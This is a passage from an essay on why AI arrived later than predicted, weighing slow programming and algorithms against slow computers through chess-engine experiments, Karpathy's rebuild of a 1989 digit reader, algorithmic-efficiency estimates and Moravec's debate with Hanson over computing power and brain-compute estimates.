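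Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, disagreed. He saw no "wild-eyed people" in government who expected more than the state of the art allowed. He also thought that public funding was hard to start but likely to continue once it had started, but DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle three years later.

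## Did computers improve faster than people learned to program them?

In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986), a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, made the classic argument that programming had improved more slowly than computers. He pointed out that computers had become a million times better value in 30 years, doubling every 18 months. The greatest advance in programming had been the high-level language, which spares programmers from writing in the machine's elementary instructions. Brooks credited it with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He predicted that no single invention would bring even a tenfold gain in the next decade.

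### Why programming is hard to speed up

Some difficulties of programming, Brooks argued, are accidental, such as awkward languages, slow machines and long waits for a result. Others are essential, because they lie in the task itself. Programmers have to decide exactly what a program should do in every case and make all its parts fit together. Past inventions had removed accidental difficulties. If these still take up a fraction a of programmers' time, removing all of them multiplies productivity by

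1 / (1 − a).

Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths of it. Brooks did not believe that this much of the work in 1986 was still accidental.

The essential difficulty also grows with the size of the program. The parts of a program are nearly all different, because programmers turn any repeated part into a single shared one. Each new part may interfere with those already there. Ten parts make 45 pairs that could interfere, while 100 parts make 4,950. A computer with 100 times the memory can hold a program 100 times as large, but writing that program takes more than 100 times the work.

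The strongest version of the argument is that hardware improved a hundredfold every decade and programmers could not keep up. Brooks thought that many small improvements together might make programmers ten times as productive. Even if they managed that every decade, computers would pull ahead by a factor of 1,000 in 30 years. The programs that could use the extra power would also be the largest and hardest to write.

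Brooks did not expect AI to make programming ten times faster, as many people in 1986 hoped. He thought speech recognition would make little difference, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." Expert systems could valuably teach beginners the habits of the best programmers, but somebody would first have to find experts who knew why they did things and could explain it. He even doubted that programmers had much use for faster machines, because with a workstation ten times as fast they would still spend most of the day thinking.

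Brooks was asking whether AI could speed up programming. He did not address whether slow programming was holding up AI, but his argument applies to expert systems because they are programs too. He also thought hardware was the exception because no other technology in history had improved so fast, so programmers could fall behind computers without doing anything wrong.

### Vinge and Lanier

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the argument to thinking machines. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay from 1993, expected the software to take many false starts. Machines with minds would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In a later talk, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a future in which "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law". (Moore's Law is the regular doubling of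 the number of components on a chip.) In that future, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

effectiveness = k × log(hardware).

Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same fixed amount, so a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings, adds only about 20 times that amount. Vinge offered this as one way progress might disappoint, but thought it less likely than machines that surpass people. Even then, progress would be steady as long as hardware kept doubling on schedule.

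Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was harsher in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that could start machines improving themselves. He dismissed expert systems as another name the field used to sell badly designed programs. As evidence from ordinary computing, he noted that indexing his files for searching took an hour on his laptop around 1990 but all night on a much faster one ten years later. He explained that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, that many methods take more than twice as long on twice the data, and that old code clogs large programs. He called the slowdown a "reverse Moore's Law", though he admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved.

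The laptop is weak evidence about AI, since much of the extra time came from having more files. Lanier also mocked the idea that computers would become smart without people writing the software for it. The programs that now hold conversations came closer to that than he expected, because they learned most of what they can do from examples.

### Three meanings of "software"

People who blame software for the delay can mean three different things. They may mean that programmers' productivity grew slowly, so programs they knew how to write took too long to finish. They may mean that algorithms, the step-by-step methods inside programs, improved too slowly to make good use of new machines. Or they may mean that nobody knew what to program. In the late 1990s, for example, any good programmer could write a spelling checker, but nobody could write a really useful grammar checker, although personal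 computers were probably fast enough to run one. More programmers would not have helped, because none would have known what the program should do.

Brooks's argument is mainly about programmers' productivity. Vinge's false starts and Lanier's doubts are closer to the claim that nobody knew what to program, which depends on whether people can put intelligence into words. That claim is harder to test than the claims that productivity and algorithms improved slowly.

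### Was there a shortage of programming labour?

Expert systems are the best case for blaming productivity, because people had to write every rule. Hayes-Roth believed that the productivity of knowledge engineers doubled every two years. Two years after his article in *IEEE Spectrum*, Brooks wrote that programmers could never expect "twofold gains every two years". Who was right matters a great deal for the timetable. Suppose a team could write 1,000 rules in 1984. The same effort would have produced the larger systems in these years:

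| Growth in productivity | 10,000 rules (a profession) | 100,000 rules (the limits of human expertise) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, as Hayes-Roth assumed | 1991 | 1997 |
| Tenfold every decade | 1994 | 2004 |
| Fivefold every 30 years | 2027 | 2070 |

The bottom row shows the case where programmers' productivity rose over 30 years only by the amount Brooks attributed to high-level languages. In that case, slow programming could by itself explain why no expert system has replaced a profession.

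But the table holds effort constant, and a rich company or a government could have hired ten teams. Brooks put the cost of a programmer at about $100,000 a year, so even the 2,000 person-years that Lenat estimated for Cyc would have cost $200 million, which a government could have afforded. Brooks also noted that selling n copies of a program effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by n. Thousands of buyers would have shared the cost of a system with a doctor's expertise, and its builders could have bought the inference engine ready-made.

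If a shortage of labour had been the only obstacle, there should therefore have been expensive expert systems with 10,000 good rules, followed by cheaper ones. Hiring more people would not have solved the problem if the rules became harder to reconcile as they multiplied, or if the experts could not state what they knew. The labour explanation is weaker still for neural networks, because the training procedure sets the weights and nobody has to write them.

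### A modern chess program on old computers

Slow progress in algorithms is a more promising explanation. Chess allows a direct test, because old and new programs can play each other on faster or slower computers.

A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would mean examining 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly three million billion. Alpha-beta search avoids examining most of them. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. At best, this reduces the 35 moves at each step to about √35, or six, which leaves about 60 million positions.

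In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan attributes much of the progress in chess software to two later shortcuts. First, the program searches less deeply after moves that looked poor in an earlier, shallower search. Second, it stops searching when a position is so good that the opponent could move twice in a row and still not escape. Regan calculates that such shortcuts can bring the number of moves examined per step below two. Looking ten steps ahead then means examining about 2¹⁰ positions, or roughly a thousand, though the program may occasionally miss something.

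Real programs examine more than this, but the saving is still large. In *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a user of a computer-chess forum counted the positions that two programs examined to look ten moves ahead. Shredder 6, from 2002, examined 2.3 million on average, and Komodo 8, from 2014, examined 64,000. The two played about equally well at that depth, so after twelve years of better methods, a program needed to examine only about 1/36 as many positions to play at the same strength.

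Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still beat a world champion with a modern program. He used "hardware overhang" to mean that computers are good enough but the algorithms are not, which is close to the software gap. He took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of the 2010s, and limited the number of positions it could examine. It then played 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Hippke converted the limits into MIPS using old speed tests, and thought his figures were probably accurate to within 20% and certainly to within 50%.

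He measured strength on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players. A player rated x points above an opponent should score, on average, a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the points, so a lead of 200 points is worth about 76%. On a modern computer Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, manages about 70. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to win in 1997.

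The modern program's advantage was worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times the computing power. The advantage was smaller on machines of the 386 generation, which preceded the 486. A very slow computer examines too few positions for choosing them well to make much difference. Programs that judge positions with a neural network lost more strength on slow hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice the computing power of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

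Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examined per second on old machines. He now concluded that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC of 1997, while the programs of the day reached it only on PCs of about 2006. His published figures allow an earlier date. They imply that Stockfish needs to examine roughly 83,000 positions per move to play at 2,850, which would take about 13 seconds on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, at 6,200 positions a second. Hippke warned that his dates for early machines could be wrong by "a factor of a few" in speed. He also had to recompile the program to run on them, and their memory was smaller than in his tests. The evidence is too imprecise to narrow the date further than the mid-1990s.

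Chess therefore had a software gap equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, but machines still won because IBM made up for it with special chips. Experts had disagreed about whether that was possible. In 1990 Hans Berliner, who had built a leading chess machine, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. That same year the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor predicted that looking 14 or 15 moves ahead would give a rating of 3,400. Regan observes that Deep Blue fell between the two predictions, well short of 3,400 but good enough to beat Kasparov.

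### An old chess program on new computers

The reverse experiment is to run an old program on a modern computer and see how much it gains. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke played Rebel 6, from one of the strongest families of programs of the 1980s and 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure the gap between the programs, which could be 800 rating points or 1,500.

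He then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running it in those years, but the 2013 version needed 32 times the computing power to match the 2021 version, so the algorithms improved faster than the machines. Faster hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the gain in rating points, depending on the rating list used for the total, and better algorithms accounted for the rest. Hippke had time to test only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. The newer version also judged positions with a neural network, which people could hardly have trained on the computers of the 1990s.

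Silver (2014), a journalist at the chess software company ChessBase, ran a smaller match after hearing two strong players claim that chess programs had improved only because computers were faster. The match, reported in *Komodo 8*, was between the new Komodo on a smartphone and a 2006 version of Shredder on a desktop computer that ran about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are very few, ChessBase was selling Komodo, and a 2006 program may not use a later processor well, but the result agrees with Hippke's.

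The claim that algorithms improved slowly is wrong, at least for chess. The gap Hippke found on 1990s machines also measures how much programmers discovered over the following 20 years.

### A 1989 digit reader with later methods

A better test for vision than chess is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Chess was never among the abilities that computers acquired late, and chess programs search through moves where people rely on perception. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. Training it on 7,291 small grey images, each shown 23 times, took three days on a Sun workstation. It then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits.

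In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to find out how much 33 years of research could improve it. The original images seem to be lost, so he took random samples of digits from MNIST, a larger collection, matching the original image size and number of images. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 errors, which is the fair baseline for judging his later changes.

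He then added later methods one after another:

| Version | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, rebuilt | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| Also with a modern procedure for correcting the weights | 72 |
| Also with copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler kind of unit | 32 |
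| 1989 methods with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| Later methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

Later methods alone cut the errors by about 60%, and the finished network needed no extra time to read a digit. Training took almost four times as long, however, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could have afforded that. Seven times as much data also helped, but Karpathy showed the 50,000 images to the network 100 times over. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images shown, the Sun would have needed

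3 days × (50,000 × 100) / (7,291 × 23) ≈ 89 days.

The experiment is also evidence against the idea that programming tools held back neural networks. LeCun's group described their network in a simulator whose commands resemble those that researchers use today. Karpathy still used the same basic method, training layers of units by correcting their weights a little after each error.

Ignorance of later methods therefore held computer vision back in 1989, since those methods would have cut errors on this task by a factor of two or three. But Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. Many of the other inventions of those 33 years help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

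### How fast did algorithms improve elsewhere?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that looked beyond chess and digits. It covered chess, Go, physics simulations, programs that solve logical puzzles, and mixed-integer programming. Mixed-integer programming is a form of linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Airlines, for example, use it to assign aircraft, which cannot be divided. Across these areas, gains from better algorithms over several decades were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

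Grace advised readers to treat these figures as optimistic. People notice problems where progress is fast, and progress is probably faster on problems with a clear measure of success. Understanding a story or crossing a street had no such measure in the 1980s. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms generally stagnated while hardware improved rapidly.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. A doubling every two years would have given an 11-fold gain. For language models, the most quoted estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

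Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of basic design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

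Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Since then most have been Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with each other. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer. To reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest models of 2023:

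| Change | Estimated saving in computation in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

The top two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both changes help larger models more. For small models, the gain from algorithms over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's Law. Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware therefore depends on the size of the model.

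These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the trend for the largest models extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better. The same review found that estimates of yearly software progress in AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold when their margins of error are included, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

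A separate experiment supports the finding for small models, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published model designs of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. Over the six years, better designs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and better text reduced it by a factor of 12. The designs improved by about 24% a year, which is slower than doubling every two years. Patel and Han think the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger models trainable, rather than because they saved computation. Earlier designs tended to break down as models grew.

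An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in a simple model. Economists usually write the capability of AI as

C = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Under this formula, algorithms ten times as good are worth ten times the computing power, on any machine and in any year. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. Once the algorithms have caught up with the machines, further ideas are worth nothing until the machines improve. Real progress lies somewhere between the two, but the evidence on language models rules out the simple product.

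Computers in the 1980s were far below even the "small" scale of these experiments. The trend that Gundlach and colleagues fitted starts at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which a 1-MIPS computer would need more than 300 years to perform. Knowing about Transformers in 1985 would have been little use to someone with only such a machine.

### Why nobody found the methods sooner

Experiments that run new methods on old machines show what someone with perfect hindsight could have done. Karpathy knew which few ideas had survived 33 years of research, whereas someone in 1989 would have had to pick them out from all the ideas that failed. Each attempt took three days then, which allowed about 120 attempts a year. On Karpathy's laptop, 120 runs of the rebuilt network take three hours.

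Chess programmers came to depend on fast machines in the same way. The discussion of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* explains that Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of quick games, and Regan notes that programmers now set the values in the scoring formula by massive testing. The program that could have beaten Kasparov on a desktop computer of the mid-1990s was therefore developed partly with computers that did not exist until much later. It is hard to divide the delay between hardware and software because some of the software was late as a result of the hardware being late.

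The experiments are also limited to tasks that fit on an old computer. Nobody can yet test whether a 486 could have held a conversation with the right program, because no known program that converses well would run on it, though a much smaller one may be possible.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may do worse than their rivals in small trials but better in large ones, so researchers without large computers would reject them. Karpathy found an example when he shrank a Transformer for images to about the size of the 1989 network and trained it on the same digits. It did worse than LeCun's design.

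## Were the computers too slow?

In a 1998 essay, Moravec argued that AI progressed slowly for three decades because the computers its programmers used hardly improved, not because software fell behind hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Moravec called this the "big freeze".

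### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The figure of 100,000 describes what a given sum of money could buy. Moravec put the doubling time at two years until 1980 and at 18 months during the 1980s, which gives

20/2 + 10/1.5 ≈ 16.7 doublings, and 2^16.7 ≈ 100,000.

AI groups took nearly all of this improvement in the form of lower prices:

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Tens of millions of dollars in 1998 terms | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
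| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Later their sponsors paid for medium-sized machines, and in the 1970s the centres made do with ageing ones. Funding recovered in the early 1980s, but many more groups were sharing it. Researchers also liked having a computer to themselves, even a slow one, after years of waiting their turn on a shared machine.

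Some researchers thought existing computers were fast enough. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, wrote that the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls coming to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he was writing a program to judge distances from pairs of images and the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow even for that.

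After 1990, computer prices had little further to fall, and the power available to AI programs began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

These figures give a rough idea of how long the freeze delayed AI. The supercomputers of 1990 managed about 1,000 MIPS, a speed that ordinary AI programs would have reached in about 1999. A researcher with a supercomputer in 1990 would therefore have been about nine years ahead of the field. But conversation and driving came 12 to 27 years later than promised in the 1980s. Slow computers can explain the rest of the delay only if even the largest machines were too slow.

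### Vision, reading and speech

Moravec's main evidence came from robot vision, his own field. He listed what programs could do at each speed while keeping up with events:

| Speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads |
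| 1,000 MIPS | Perceive the surroundings roughly in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Researchers could try the harder tasks on slow machines if they were willing to wait. Programs that found objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take 3.6 seconds, which is fast enough to start being useful in a robot.

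On this scale, an ordinary AI group's computers were too slow to follow a road in 1987, when DARPA gave up its vehicle. The 10,000 MIPS that DARPA's planners wanted for a thinking machine would have been enough to pick parts out of a bin. But computer speed does not explain the whole delay in driving, which involves more than following a road. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles were making long road trips at about 100 MIPS in the 1990s, yet the public had to wait until 2020 for a driverless taxi.

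Character reading and speech recognition improved at similar computer speeds. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as common computers reached 10 MIPS. These programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The dictation program Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation, but it also had special circuits that provided another 100 MIPS for processing sound, and it needed hundreds of hours of recorded speech for training.

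Moravec concluded from this that the best way to produce software depended on the computer's speed. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were ones a skilled person had pared down by hand to save instructions. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many possible interpretations of its input using many adjustable values, and a learning procedure set those values better than an overworked programmer could. People wrote robot programs by hand when the programs filled a few hundred thousand bytes. By 1998 they filled tens of millions, and most of their content came from examples.

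If that is right, a faster computer can reduce the programming a task requires. Brooks had assumed instead that people would write larger programs for larger computers, which would take more work. Both can be true, because Brooks was writing about programs in which people have to design every part. But machines eventually learned most of the abilities that came late.

Speed also helped with abstract reasoning. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer at Argonne National Laboratory. On a typical AI machine of the 1980s the same run would have taken almost five years.

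This evidence shows that abilities and computer speed rose together, but it doesn't show that speed was the cause. Methods also improved over the same years, and the reruns of old programs show that better methods could achieve a good deal without faster machines.

### Chess and Deep Blue

Chess comes closest to a controlled test of Moravec's claim, because the freeze in computing power did not affect chess programmers. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all lent or built fast machines for them because the games were good advertising. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997. For most of that period, robots ran on computers of 1 MIPS or less, and in the 1980s they still could not reliably cross a room.

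Some of the best chess machines had circuits designed only for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the earlier machines that led to Hsu's own design for IBM. Belle, from Bell Laboratories, reached national master level in the early 1980s. Deep Thought reached grandmaster level in 1988, with a rating above 2,650 over 25 games.

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer needs 16,000 instructions for each position, so its speed at chess was equivalent to

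200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. Hsu allowed up to 40,000 instructions per position, which gives 8 million MIPS. For any other purpose the machine was far slower. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives its speed as 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second, several hundred times less than either figure for chess.

Hsu did not think speed had won the match by itself. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz, running on a supercomputer, lost 4–0 to David Levy, a human master of about the same strength who knew how to exploit its weaknesses. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then found its weak points and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. For the 1997 match he put as much chess knowledge as possible on the chips and let the team adjust between games how much each feature of a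 position counted. More programming could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

Hsu also gives figures for the benefit of one idea, quiescence search. A program that stops its search in the middle of an exchange of pieces may count a captured queen as a gain and miss the recapture on the next move. Quiescence search avoids this by following the captures until the position is quiet. In an early test, it improved play as much as looking four moves further ahead, which would mean examining up to 1,000 times as many positions. Quiescence search itself only doubles to quadruples the number. It could therefore help a program as much as a computer 250 to 500 times as fast.

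Chess supports Moravec's argument because it had fast computers and advanced, while fields without them stalled. But chess also suits fast computers unusually well, because its rules fully define the game and a program that looks further ahead nearly always plays better. Looking further ahead does little to help a robot that cannot tell a shadow from a step.

### Whose computer counts?

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked which computers were supposed to have held AI back. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could have sped it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best machine any researcher has, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990, but he had described only typical ones. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection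 Machines, powerful parallel computers, before 1990.

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer. Only a handful existed, nearly all of them in weapons laboratories or used for codebreaking, and he thought they were more valuable doing other work. Robotics groups had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision instead. These took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

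In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, and tried his robot program on a CM-2 with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the surroundings. The readings and the map were separate grids that the program had to realign repeatedly, so the processors spent much of their time passing data to one another. He arranged the program in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories were largely unused.

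This is one person's experience with one program, and Moravec acknowledged that the CM-2 worked very well on problems that fit a regular grid. But it shows that the largest machines' speed on paper overstates what AI researchers could get from them.

Moravec first answered the question of dismissing researchers by saying that moving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would give those sites a hundred times the power, or a lead of about seven years, but that the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining researcher would still have ten times as much money, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the funding.

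Moravec then described a simple model in which a thousand researchers share a fixed computer budget. The budget buys each of them 100 MIPS in the first year, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, which each researcher has by year 20. With 125 researchers on the same budget, each has eight times the power and reaches that level in year 17. Ten researchers reach it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years, because many discoveries depend on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

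In this model, both computers and people limit progress. Hanson noted that it still lacked an estimate of how many trials AI would take and how much each would cost. He added that unless hiring everyone at once had some disadvantage, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of people. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still believed that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

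*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates the computation used to train 121 milestone systems between 1952 and 2022. Before about 2010, the amount doubled every 17 to 29 months. Even at the slow end of that range, it would have grown about 5,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, so the leading learning programs apparently did use more computation over those years. However, the trend covers the whole period before 2010, and growth during the freeze may have been slower. The estimates also measure total operations rather than speed. A researcher who lets a program run for three days instead of one minute uses over 4,000 times as much computation on the same 1-MIPS machine, so the computation used in training could have grown a great deal without faster computers.

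Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, character reading and chess because they thought these fields depended on fast computers. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had. Progress in the fields that depend on speed would naturally follow computer speed, so it is little evidence about the rest of AI.

Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by copying only conscious thought. He argued that most human competence is unconscious and that reproducing it would take enormous amounts of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but conceded that larger AI systems would need much more experimenting and data collection than anyone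 had yet attempted.

Later progress in computer conversation settled part of this dispute. Conversation seems clearly to be a problem limited by knowledge, since a program needs to know about many subjects to discuss whatever comes up. Computers learned to converse by processing vast amounts of text on very large machines. Hanson was right that speed alone would not supply the knowledge, but the researchers who had chosen such problems to avoid needing fast computers turned out to need them too.

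Moravec's argument doesn't fit expert systems well, because slow computers can explain their failure only indirectly. Hand-written rules were attractive partly because they needed little computing power, and the learning programs that might have replaced them needed far more.

### How much computing does a brain need?

In 1998, Moravec estimated that human-level AI requires 10¹⁴ operations per second. He multiplied his figure for the retina, 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), by 100,000.

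His own estimates changed. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10¹², which he says other researchers found horribly pessimistic. He thought then that an effort like the Apollo moon programme could reach it in about ten years. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought that engineers could close the gap in a decade. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which gave 10¹⁴.

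That step is the weakest, because the retina is a thin, flat and highly specialized sheet, while the rest of the brain is a dense three-dimensional network that does other things. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the essay alongside Hanson, argued for scaling by the number of neurons instead. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he suggested that Moravec's total was 10 to 100 times too small. He must have meant too large, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since evolution can as easily build one large neuron as two small ones. He acknowledged that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

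The starting figure is also uncertain. Moravec assumed a program that detects edges and movement does everything the retina does. If the retina does more, 100 instructions per detection is too few.

He also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check would have worked about as well with a tenth or a hundredth. The later experiments in which Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS weaken the check further, because by the same reasoning they would mean that Kasparov was using less than a millionth of his brain's power.

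Later estimates vary widely, but Moravec's is not an outlier:

| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons in the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulating the brain itself, in increasing detail | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Modelling the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

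The very high figures, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces, are for copying a brain rather than matching what it can do. The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He put less weight on estimates from the retina, partly because it differs so much from the rest of the brain.

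Because computing power grows exponentially, large errors in these estimates move the date by a comparatively small amount. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years if computers double in power every one to two years. Even the 10,000-fold range in Carlsmith's main estimate corresponds to 13 to 27 years.

Hardware became fast enough roughly when Moravec had predicted. In 2020, Carlsmith noted, a single processor that performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second cost about $10,000. That was ten times the price Moravec had in mind, but he had named the 2020s as the decade. Matching the brain also requires memory, which Moravec put at 100 million megabytes, and Carlsmith warned that a fast processor is of little use if it cannot store and fetch data quickly enough.

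No machine in 2020 matched a person, partly because training a mind takes far more computing power than running one, and Moravec's estimate was for running one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to learn how. Moravec did foresee that large computers would do the training and smaller ones would run the result. He suggested that the training machines might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer, but that figure was much too low.

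### Today's training runs on the computers of 1986

Since about 2010, the computation used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster than computers have improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* found that it doubled every four to nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth since 2010 at about 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of it to developers spending more money. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training computation for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

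Even the modest experiments at the start of this period would have been impractical on the computers of the freeze. A small vision network from the University of Montreal in 2010 took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train, which would have taken 11 years on a 1-MIPS machine.

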